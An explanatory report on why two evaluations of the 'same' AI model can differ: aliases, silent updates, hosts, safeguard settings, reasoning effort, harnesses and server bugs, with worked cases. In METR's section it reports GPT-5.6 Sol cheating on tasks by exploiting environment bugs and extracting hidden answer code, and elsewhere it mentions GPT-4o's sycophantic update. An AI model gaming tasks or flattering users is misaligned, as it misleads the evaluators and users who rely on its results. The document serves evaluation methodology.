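# Did Two Testers Examine the Same AI Model? Silent Updates, Serving Differences and Safeguard Settings

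## What one model name can refer to

Most people who use a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, never have a copy of it. They send requests to a company that runs the model on its own machines, and each request includes a model name, such as gpt-6-astra or claude-opus-5-5. Independent testers mostly work the same way. A university group or government institute sends a few hundred prompts under one name, grades the answers, and publishes a score under that name. The company uses the name to direct requests to the right machines, but the name is much less reliable for readers trying to work out what the tester examined.

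Suppose two testers each send 100 harmful requests to a model with the same name, and one counts 94 refusals and the other 71. The testers may have examined different systems, or they may have used different methods, such as other requests or another rule for what counts as a refusal. The gap may also be due to chance, since models usually choose their words partly at random and 100 requests are only a sample of those a tester could have written. If a system refuses 90% of such requests, two tests of 100 requests each will differ by more than eight points about one time in twenty, so chance could easily explain 94 against 86 but could hardly explain 94 against 71. The three causes can also add up or partly cancel out. A reader has to establish first whether both testers examined the same system, because any estimate of how much grading or chance contributed assumes that they did.

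### From the request to the answer

A request goes first to an endpoint, an address where a company accepts requests for a named model. One model may have several endpoints. The company that runs the model for users is its host, which is not always its developer. If the developer publishes the model's weights for download, making it an "open-weight" model, any company with enough hardware can host it. After a request reaches the endpoint, the host's router picks the machines that will process it.

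The provider or the application may put a system prompt, a set of instructions, before the user's message. A safeguard classifier, a system separate from the model, may screen the request, the answer or both. It can block either one or trigger a fallback, in which a second, usually weaker model answers the flagged request.

A model consists of its weights, the numbers that the developer set in training. A fixed set of weights is called a snapshot. Hosts often apply quantization, which means storing or computing with those numbers at lower precision to save memory and money. A reasoning-effort setting controls how much the model computes before it answers. In tests with tools, such as web search or code execution, the tester also needs a harness, which is software that runs the tools, keeps the memory, retries failed calls and decides how much of the earlier work the model receives at each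 step.

The served system consists of the weights, system prompt, classifiers, settings, software and hardware that produce the answer. Different parties control these parts, and most changes to them don't change the model's name. A snapshot's name should change when the weights do, but an alias is a name that the provider may later point to a newer snapshot.

| Layer | Who can change it | Does the public name change with it? |
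|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer; any host, if the weights are open | Yes for a snapshot's own identifier, no for an alias |
| Numerical precision | The host | Rarely |
| System prompt | The provider in its own apps; the tester or application builder elsewhere | No |
| Safeguard classifiers | The developer or the host | Usually not |
| Reasoning effort | The tester, within the levels on offer; the provider sets the default | No |
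| Tools and harness | The tester, except for tools that the provider runs | No |
| Serving software and hardware | The host | No |
| Routing | The host, or a reseller between host and user | No |

The spelling of a model name doesn't show whether it refers to one fixed snapshot or can move to a newer one. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists the Claude model name claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. But claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with that generation. Google moves its "latest" names, such as gemini-flash-latest, to each new release after two weeks' notice by email, and says its "stable" names usually don't change. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, chat-latest moved to a new snapshot in June, August and October 2026, while gpt-5.6 refers to a model whose full name is gpt-5.6-sol.

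Providers routinely change the systems around a model's weights without changing its name. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model identifier but reserves the right to alter the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next word. It says an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause if a customer notices unexpected behavior under a stable name. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026 list a text watermark on the output of three models already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and on the 25th it fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded their understanding of pictures. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If one tester had measured image skills on the 23rd and another on the 30th, they would have published results under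 the same name for two systems with different abilities.

That fix was not a silent update, because OpenAI published it with a date and the names of the models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term only for changes that affect behavior and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and a date. By this definition, an unannounced change to a safety classifier is a silent update even if the weights stay the same. A well-documented change can still mislead readers who look only at the name. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the identifier deepseek-chat while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

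Two testers can also reach different systems on the same afternoon. Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps begin each conversation with a system prompt, and Anthropic's *System prompts* says that updates to this prompt do not apply to the programming interface (API), which software uses to send requests. The model therefore receives different instructions when one tester uses the app and another uses the API. The tester using the app cannot always look up its instructions, because Anthropic publishes only one version, which is used in some chats without web search.

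The choice of endpoint also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer's page for its flagship model, lists five levels of reasoning effort and many built-in tools, but the tools work only through the Responses endpoint. OpenAI also monitors supported Responses requests for misaligned behavior, and the monitor can stop a conversation for review. Testers on the older Chat Completions endpoint would use the same model name without those tools, and OpenAI does not describe the monitor as covering their requests.

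With open-weight models, one name can refer to even more things. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied 29 hosts over the last quarter of 2025 and found that 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. They separate three meanings of "the model". A family is a product line. A variant is a named version within it, such as a "thinking" edition or a dated release. A checkpoint, or snapshot, is one exact set of weights. A claim about a checkpoint needs evidence about the weights, which Li and colleagues do not claim to have for every host. Their measurements of price, speed, capacity and errors show that the services differ, but not whether the answers are equally good.

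For *IB²*, a benchmark of office work from Iterate.ai, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on identical weights, at the same stated precision, through two hosts. One run scored 26.12 and the other 62.25. The first host rejected requests with more than four images, although the benchmark sometimes required thirteen. The second cut answers off at 32,768 tokens (word fragments), although it advertised a maximum eight times as high. The benchmark counts failed responses against the score, and each host had a single run, so the gap is not evidence of a typical difference between hosts. But a reader who saw only the model's name would have attributed both scores to the model.

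### Identifiers and configurations

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe this problem with terms from computer security. They distinguish an identifier, such as a model name, from the configuration it refers to. The configuration, which corresponds closely to the served system, includes any component that may materially affect the behavior under test: weights, prompts, classifiers, settings, serving code, hardware and routing. A *resolution* is the mapping from the identifier to the configuration. An identifier may also refer to nothing, for example after the provider has withdrawn the model.

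A resolution is stable for an identifier *i* over a context *C* if every observation *c* within *C* leads to the same configuration *s*, or r(i; c) = s for all c in C. The context is a period of time, a group of users, a region, or some combination of these, so a claim that a name is stable is incomplete without for how long, for whom and where. GPT-6 Sol's name was not stable over time for image tasks between 22 and 30 September. A name can also be unstable across users. Claude Fable 5.1 by default returns an error for certain requests that edit the earlier part of a conversation, but only on accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Names can also be unstable across regions, since OpenAI's models on Amazon's Bedrock service support different features in different Amazon regions.

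A claim is *bound* if its identifier resolves stably over the whole context in which people will use the claim, and *unbound* otherwise. The claim "the weights file with this hash has 70 billion parameters" is bound, because anyone, in any year and country, can check whether a file has that hash. The claim "model X refuses 94% of harmful requests", based on a test in March, is unbound for a reader in June if the provider may have replaced the classifiers behind that name since the test. The claim may still be true, but even if the test was flawless and the system has not changed, the June reader cannot confirm this because they have no way to recover the system that the tester examined.

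Ristea and Mavroudis argue that when a model name lacks a stable reference, a failed replication can mean that the first claim was wrong, that the two methods differ, or that the system changed under the same name. The replicator cannot tell which of these happened. A stable reference would rule out the third explanation. Researchers who had tested GPT-4o shortly before OpenAI's unannounced update of April 2025 faced this problem.

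A provider can change what a model name refers to without changing the name, which is not possible with a file hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces, for all practical purposes, a different string. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, uses three kinds of reference. A branch name is designed to move to newer versions, a tag by convention stays on one version, and a commit hash always identifies the same version. A model alias works like a branch name, and a snapshot identifier works like a tag.

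Few hosts offer anything like the commit hash. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and seven hosts and found that only one host, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps older versions available. None of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system behind the API was the one in the published safety evaluation. A hash also covers only the content it was computed from, so a hash of the weights does not identify the system prompt, the classifiers or the precision.

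Some providers attach other labels to their answers. OpenAI has returned a code, the "system fingerprint", which it describes as identifying the configuration that served a request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt from one account under six model names. The most stable name, a dated GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the alias gpt-4.1 returned 223. They conclude that none of the six names resolves stably, which goes further than the data allow. Their own definition of instability requires *materially* different configurations, and OpenAI does not document exactly what makes the code change. The 37 codes could come from many systems that behave differently, or from one system running on several arrangements of servers. With this many codes under one name, a changed code is poor evidence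 of a changed model.

Testers can check which system a model name referred to in two ways. The provider can supply attestation, a signed and hardware-backed statement of which software and weights produced an output. Outsiders can instead store outputs from a known version and later test whether new outputs appear to come from the same source. Interpreting the result of such a test requires knowing its false-alarm rate (how often it reports a difference when there is none) and its power (how often it detects a difference that exists). A test with low power will often miss real changes, so finding no difference is only weak evidence that the system stayed the same.

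### The bare model and the product

Two testers may also deliberately run different tests, both legitimate. One may want to measure what the weights can do with as little interference as possible, and the other what a paying customer receives.

Testing a model without its safeguards suits questions about worst-case danger. If a thief copies the weights, or a user finds a way around the classifiers, the surrounding safeguards no longer help. A developer that wants to know how much protection a model needs also has to measure what it could do unprotected. Developers do this with a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow requests without the usual refusals. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.7 gives some dangerous-capability results as the highest figure across several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. These maximums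 are a sensible upper estimate of what the model can do, but they are a poor forecast of what a customer will encounter, and they may come from different snapshots.

The second test suits questions about use, such as how often the product refuses reasonable requests, whether it finishes long tasks and what an ordinary person could get out of it. Refusals, output limits and fallbacks belong in the result because customers encounter them too. It is also the only test most outsiders can run on models with unpublished weights. Stenstrom and colleagues argue that a model-only score does not exist for such systems, since no evaluator controls the route, the precision and the request limits together. They attach each score to eight items: model and revision, serving route, precision, reasoning effort, request limits, tools, output format and harness. The list is a good start, but it is based on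 office tasks and has no separate entries for safeguard classifiers or the provider's system prompt, which could matter more in a safety test than the eight items listed.

Developers sometimes sell versions of a model with different safeguards under separate names. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.2, but only organizations that pass its verification programs can use it. More often, one name covers both versions. A laboratory may report that a model found and exploited a software flaw, while an outside group reports that the model declined to try. If the laboratory ran a helpful-only model and the outside group used the public API, both reports can be accurate, but an average of their results would not describe either system.

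## Establishing which version each report describes

Readers with two reports on one model can fill in the same nine-field record for each report and compare the entries before running any tests of their own. They should mark an entry as *stated* if the testers give the fact, *inferable* if something else in the report or in the provider's documentation implies it, and *unknown* otherwise. A field that is unknown in both records doesn't count as a match.

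Every test needs its own record of the version tested, because one report can cover several systems. A system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, may contain dozens of tests run on more than one version.

| Field | Where testers usually give it | What follows if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifier | Methods section, or an appendix that lists the models | The reader knows the product line but not the snapshot |
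| Test dates | Methods or limitations section; sometimes only the released data | Nobody can trace an alias to a snapshot, and the publication date gives only a latest possible date |
| Endpoint and host | Setup or computing section | The developer's own API is a fair guess for a closed model; for open weights there is no good guess |
| Safeguards on or off | Next to the results in a developer's report; outside testers often leave it out | An outsider with an ordinary account probably met the public safeguards; a developer's test could have run either way |
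| System prompt | Appendix of prompts | An API test may have had none; an app test had whatever the provider used that day |
| Reasoning effort | Table headings, figure legends or a list of settings | Probably the default, which the reader must look up for the test date |
| Harness | Methods section, or the released code | The reader cannot separate the model's share of an agent's score from the software's |
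| Grader | Scoring section | Two rates with one name may count different things |
| Who supplied the access | Opening note, footnote or acknowledgements | Probably a public account, though special access sometimes goes unmentioned |

### The identifier and the date

An identifier is exact if it refers to one snapshot. If the testers used an alias, a reader also needs the date of the test to look up which snapshot the alias pointed to. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of the advice that eighteen models give, handles this well. Its appendix lists each model's name as it was used in the calls, and its data files include the time of each call made through an alias. The files do not include the name of the snapshot that answered, so the reader still depends on the provider's history of where an alias like gpt-4o pointed on that day.

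Testers also get identifiers wrong. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, includes a December 2025 study of financial exams whose table of snapshots has several identifiers or dates that do not match the providers' records. Looking up each identifier in the provider's list takes a few minutes and is worth doing even if the identifier field seems complete.

Most papers that evaluate language models don't say when the tests were run. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched for such papers and found 18,574. Of those it could examine in full text, 18.4% give the evaluation date. It had to estimate the date for many of the others, which may have affected its results considerably. On a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time. Among the 746 papers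 that stated their date and used a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Some of the difference may come from dating the other papers' tests too late. But researchers who report dates may also be more careful and choose newer models, so the difference doesn't directly measure the error from estimating dates.

For chatbots, even an exact date may not identify the version. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, could generate sexualized images of minors, and regulators in several jurisdictions acted. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI later deployed as a remedy. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven developers that run both an API and a chatbot, and none disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. If a tester used an app, the identifier is therefore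 usually unknown, even if the tester recorded the date.

### The system around the weights

*EPC* (2026), a protocol for measuring the preferences of models that evaluate other systems, shows why the host field is useful. It measured GPT-4o through two third-party gateways, api2d and DMXAPI, between 27 May and 27 June 2026, and notes that nobody had replicated the results on OpenAI's own API. One measured effect reversed direction within four weeks. OpenAI could have changed the model, a gateway could have changed where it sent the requests, or the measurement could be noisy. If the report had named only "GPT-4o", few readers would have thought of the gateways.

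The access field often helps the reader fill in the safeguards field. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, can switch off developers' cyber classifiers because it is a trusted testing partner. It did so in its cyber evaluations and warns that the public does not get models under these conditions. A university group with an ordinary account cannot switch them off. If two reports disagree about whether a model will attack a server, the reader should find out how each group got its access. Special access doesn't always mean that the safeguards were off, so the safeguards entry should stay unknown until the testers state the setting.

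Many testers leave out the reasoning effort, which can change results. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclose even whether reasoning was on or off, a less detailed fact than the effort level. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), a benchmark of reverse engineering, gives results for thirteen settings that OpenAI ran internally with three models, and higher effort raised the share of fully solved tasks for all three. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort solved 72.2% of tasks on the first attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, solved 55.8% at its maximum. Without the effort levels, a reader would see a gap of 16 points but could not know that the weaker result came from the higher setting. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6 an "ultra" mode, which uses subagents to speed up complex work, so a result labeled "GPT-5.6 Sol" may come from more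 than one agent.

The harness can affect scores as much as the effort setting. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compares two designs of a coding agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its second-highest effort ("xhigh"), the design with a verification step scored 98.97 and the text-only design 92.34. Raising the effort to the maximum added 3.63 points to the text-only design's score, about half the gap between the two designs. The preprint gives the version number of the command-line tool and the rules added since the earlier runs, and cautions against comparing the new scores with the earlier ones because the model and several parts of the harness changed together.

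A test's grader can change while its name stays the same. In the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests into one and renamed "violence" to "gore". According to the card, OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets evolve, and readers should generally not compare scores in the card's tables with scores from elsewhere. An outside group that reused the older harassment test would therefore have no matching figure in the new card.

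### What developers disclose about versions

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) sets out what a developer should report about its tests of dangerous capabilities. The standard has 28 criteria, which its designers refined with advice from 23 outside experts. Each criterion is graded as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Two items in the section on model elicitation deal with the model's version.

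Under item 3(i), the developer must state which instances of the model it tested and label any that are identical to the released version. For each instance, it must also state whether the full release safeguards, a reduced set or a minimal set was in place. If the developer tested only earlier or alternative instances, full credit also requires an estimate of how much their capabilities differ from those of the released model. McCaslin and colleagues prescribe no method for the estimate because they think none is well established. A developer could run both versions on a benchmark where neither scores near the maximum, or describe how their training differed and what effect that probably had. They also accept a brief qualitative description, so "somewhat less capable than the released model" might pass, though it would do little to help a reader interpret a ten-point difference between two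 results.

Item 3(ii) covers which safeguards were active in each evaluation, such as refusal training, content classifiers or the deliberate removal of hazardous knowledge, and whether the testers tried to get around them. For full credit, the developer must describe how rigorous the attempts were, for example in hours spent, or explain why it made none. If refusals affected the results, it should disclose by how much, for instance by counting the refused questions. The reader needs this count because a low score with many refusals may reflect the safeguards rather than the model's capability. Removing safeguards doesn't always raise scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model report in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the extra training that removes refusals also damages performance.

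They wrote the standard for chemical and biological benchmarks and think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity, but they warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming exercises (in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses) or for studies of how much a model helps human novices. The standard also covers only the reporting, so a developer can meet it with badly designed tests. It has another gap for comparing two testers, because neither item requires a test date or an identifier that an outsider could use in an API request. In the sample answer, a developer describes an invented model as "Apex 2.7-post", identical to the version released on a given day. Outsiders could probably find that version from its release date, but they would have no release date to help them find "Apex 2.7-pre". *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer reporting scheme, covers some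 of this with a log of each run as it happened and criteria for when to repeat the evaluation.

Abraham and Bucknall measured how far developers' public information allows this kind of matching. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, scores each of the nine developers on 29 questions in seven groups, including versioning, changelogs and the traceability of safety evaluations. One rater answered the questions from public documentation and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a quoted passage with its URL and access date. A co-author then checked whether the passages supported the scores but did not rescore the developers, so there is no estimate of how often two raters would agree. Much of the documentation dates from May 2026 or earlier, and developers may have changed their practices since.

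The individual answers are more useful than the totals, which run from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. All nine developers offer versioned or dated identifiers, and five document an identifier that customers can pin to keep using one fixed snapshot. Only two publish a central map from aliases to the snapshots they currently stand for, so a reader who finds one of the other seven developers' aliases in a report may have to search release notes. Only Anthropic identifies the pinned snapshot used in its safety evaluation, and only in part, because some figures in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card come from other internal snapshots. The table still gives Anthropic a full point because this question can only be scored 0 or 1.

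Abraham and Bucknall write that four of the nine developers document behavior changes for particular versions, but the code in the same sentence, C2, records three. The number needs checking before anyone cites it, and their public spreadsheet of scores should settle which is right. They also use claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, although it is a fixed snapshot. The error doesn't change any count, but a reader who relied on the example would wrongly mark a test of claude-sonnet-4-6 as a test of a name that can later point to a different version.

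Their worked example is GPT-5. OpenAI's system card gives safety scores for variants it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers can request gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which dated snapshot corresponds to either name. Suppose an outside group sends harmful requests to gpt-5-2025-08-07 and gets unsafe answers more often than the card's figure for gpt-5-thinking would predict. The group cannot tell whether it has contradicted OpenAI or tested another version. OpenAI could have prevented this by printing the API identifier above each column of scores. Outsiders would still have had to take its word for the match, and its terms of use might discourage them from checking.

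### Two reports on GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI published its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR mainly tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. One of OpenAI's tests measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model retrieves with its tools. The model scored 1.000 on attacks through connectors (links to outside services) and 0.910 on attacks through search and function calls.

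People combine these two results. A company deciding whether to let the model work unattended, for example, might reason that the model can handle about eleven hours of software work and mostly ignores planted instructions. That reasoning assumes both results describe the same system. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes comparing two studies on their object, population, conditions, outcome and period before joining their conclusions, and requires separate evidence to bridge any difference. Reynolds does not accept a shared product name as evidence that the object is the same. The record below covers the object, conditions and period in more detail.

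| Field | METR's time-horizon test | OpenAI's prompt-injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifier | Unknown: OpenAI supplied two versions of "GPT-5.6 Sol", and METR gives no dated name | Stated as gpt-5.6-sol, without a date |
| Test dates | Inferable only as before 26 June 2026 | Inferable only as before 26 June 2026 |
| Endpoint and host | API stated; OpenAI as host inferable; endpoint unknown | OpenAI as host inferable; endpoint unknown |
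| Safeguards | Unknown | Inferable: system-level safeguards off |
| System prompt | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reasoning effort | Unknown | Unknown |
| Harness | Inferable: METR's ReAct agent harness | Unknown |
| Grader | Stated for cheating, which gives three different results | Unknown |
| Who supplied the access | Stated: OpenAI, under a confidentiality agreement | Inferable: OpenAI's own staff |

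The most important missing information is about safeguards. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, but METR does not explain what the railfree version lacked or which version produced its estimates. If "railfree" means the same weights without the surrounding classifiers, the two tests could well have used one set of weights under similar conditions. If it means a model trained to refuse less, and METR's figures come from it, the weights would differ. The entry in OpenAI's column is also an inference. The card describes its disallowed-content tests as running without system-level safeguards and its jailbreak tests as running without the full production set, but it gives no such detail for prompt injection. One email would probably settle each question, so a reader with an important decision to make should write to the testers before trying anything more elaborate.

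The effort entry is almost as hard to fill in. OpenAI says in the card that it shows curves across effort levels instead of a single score, but the prompt-injection table has one number per model and no effort level. METR gives no level either. METR very likely used its ReAct harness, a program that lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools, because it compares the model's rate of cheating with that of other models on that harness. OpenAI also gave METR a guide for setting up the Codex harness, but METR does not mention whether it used it.

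METR is much more open about grading, and its results show how much that one field can change a figure. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of a task, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR's usual method counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. A second tester using the same checkpoint, effort level and harness could publish a figure many times higher or lower by treating the cheating differently.

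METR also discloses terms that affect how far readers can rely on the report as an independent check. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR informally understood this as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions because of the review. It acknowledges that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

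The system card's comparison columns can also mislead a reader. For models already on sale, such as GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested "recent snapshots" instead of copying the old results, and it warns that the values may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. A reader who compares the GPT-5.5 figures in this card and GPT-5.5's own card may therefore be comparing two snapshots, even though the developer, name and test are the same. The card also describes a preview for a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI continued testing the models and their safeguards before the general release, when it planned to update the card. If a tester used GPT-5.6 Sol after that release, a reader should fill in the safeguards field again for that report instead of copying the June entry.

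## Checking whether the served model changed between the test dates

If two records list the same host and identifier but different dates, the reader has to find out whether the system behind the name changed between those dates. The provider may have pointed the name to another model or retrained the one it was serving, or a server fault may have spoiled some of the answers. A developer can also change the application around a model without changing the model itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in spring 2026.

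### Names that move to a new model

DeepSeek introduced the name deepseek-chat in May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases behind it in nineteen months, about one every two months, so two tests of deepseek-chat four months apart very probably reached different models. In 2024 DeepSeek upgraded both deepseek-chat and a separate name, deepseek-coder, to the same model, V2.5, and kept the old names so that customers' software would keep working. According to DeepSeek's Chinese-language change log (2026), deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner pointed to deepseek-v4-flash from 24 April 2026, and the company planned to retire both old names on 24 July. News reports may not be enough to date such a change. TechNode's *DeepSeek launches V3.2 models with integrated reasoning tool use* (2025) reports that V3.2 arrived on DeepSeek's API in December 2025 but doesn't give the API name customers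 had to use for it.

Two model names can also point to the same system. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner for 1,800 simulated group discussions. Every successful run returned the same model identifier, deepseek-v4-flash, and the same fingerprint code, so the study treats the two names as two settings of one model. It adds that matching labels do not independently verify that the weights were identical.

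DeepSeek also changed which model the API name deepseek-v4-flash referred to. It introduced the name in April 2026 for a preview version, then used it for V4-Flash-0731, a later model with the same size and structure but new post-training (the stage that shapes how a model responds). DeepSeek didn't change the model in its app and on its website at that point, so an app tester and an API tester could have had different versions on the same day. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September, the name routed to that model. Three papers that tested "deepseek-v4-flash" in May, August and October 2026 would therefore have tested three different models.

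Two groups of testers encountered the September switch. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) assigns each call to V4 Flash or V4.1 Flash by date. This works if the dates are right, but "V4 Flash" still covers both the preview and the retrained version. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) dates the switch to 19 September, when the testers noticed that the API's answers contained the model name deepseek-flash instead of the name they had requested. They had last seen the old name in DeepSeek's list of models on 6 September, so their evidence only places the switch between those two dates. They excluded measurements made after the 19th from their results.

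They may have tested the new model earlier than they thought. In August they used a short command, "/no_think", to keep the model's reasoning brief, but when they repeated the runs in September, the same command made the reasoning longer. They don't give exact dates for the repeat runs, but if some took place after the 10th, the switch to V4.1 would be an obvious explanation. The command matters for the scores because any case in which the model used up its token budget scored zero, and in August this happened in 22–29% of cases.

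A reader comparing dated observations with a release log has to do roughly what *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) does with complaints about DeepSeek's style. It attributes a user's report from 30 May, based on about 500 messages, to the preview of V4 Pro rather than to the version DeepSeek released in August. It leaves an August complaint that names no version unassigned. By November 2026, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) was calling the smaller model deepseek-flash, without a version number.

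### Retrained weights

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable and avoided conflict. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, OpenAI later blamed a training update that had given too much weight to users' short-term approval, and it rolled the update back within four days. The model was labeled GPT-4o the whole time. Ristea and Mavroudis write that the shift made earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning invalid. This seems too strong, because the rollback presumably restored something close to the system that those evaluations had examined. Tests from early April and June could well be comparable, while a test run during the few days the update was live could disagree with both. Readers therefore need to look for short-lived changes around each test date as well as check whether the first and last versions match.

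In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published the best-known study of changes in a chatbot, which ran several benchmarks on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from a few months apart. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, summarize the result as measurable shifts in accuracy, formatting and safety behavior. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a change in behavior is not the same as a loss of capability. For example, a model that starts putting formatting marks around its code will fail a grader that runs the answer exactly as written, even though the code is as good as before. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, add that the 2023 study compared explicitly different versions. It is therefore evidence of how far two versions can differ, but not of providers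 changing a version without notice. Its figures are now of historical interest, but Narayanan and Kapoor's point still applies whenever a score falls between two test dates.

### Faults in the servers

In August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers, although Anthropic had not retrained the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates, the affected models and, for one bug, the share of requests affected.

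| Bug | Dates | Models | Platforms and share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for a longer context window | From 5 August; fix from 4 September, complete by 18 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August); at most 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI |
| Misconfigured servers made very unlikely tokens probable | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 (until 28 August), Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own API only; no share given |
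| A compiler bug sometimes lost the most probable token | Late August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic's own API only; no share given |

The misconfigured servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The compiler bug was harder to see because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Claude's servers split the calculation of each next token across many chips, and some steps ran at a lower numerical precision than others. Different chips could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, which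 exposed a deeper bug in the fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens.

The shares in the table set an upper limit on how much the routing bug could have affected a test. If 0.8% of a tester's requests went to the wrong servers, the bug could change a pass rate by at most 0.8 points, even if every one of those answers failed. It could not explain a ten-point gap between two tests of single questions in mid-August. In the worst hour, it could have moved a score by up to 16 points. For agents the effect can be larger, because one bad answer may ruin a long task. At a rate of 0.8%, about 15% of tasks with 20 requests each would include at least one misrouted request if the errors were independent. They were not, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Some testers would therefore have had many bad answers and others none, and an ordinary confidence interval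 would understate this variation.

The routing bug also affected some platforms more than others. A tester on Vertex AI had almost no chance of encountering it, while about 30% of Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Two careful groups could have tested Sonnet 4 on the same day and got different results because one used Google's platform and the other Anthropic's.

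Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Users began complaining in early August, but the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't start investigating until late August. Its own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports looked like random noise. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased the number of misrouted requests, but the company did not immediately connect the two.

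Anthropic published its account of the bugs on 17 September, six weeks after the first one appeared. A tester who published in August could not have seen it, so readers should also look for incident reports that came out after the paper.

Some users suspect providers of quietly serving a worse model at busy times. Anthropic denies this, saying it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders have only the company's word for this, though its detailed account of the bugs makes the denial more credible. The denial also covers only deliberate reductions. The traffic change of 29 August, a routine measure to manage load, accidentally lowered the quality of many answers.

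### OpenAI's fingerprint codes

Comparing OpenAI's "system fingerprint" codes from the two dates is an easy but often misleading way to check for such changes, as Ristea and Mavroudis found when they collected 69,600 codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent 11,600 requests under each model name, with the random seed fixed and the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks its words) at zero.

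| Model name in the request | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

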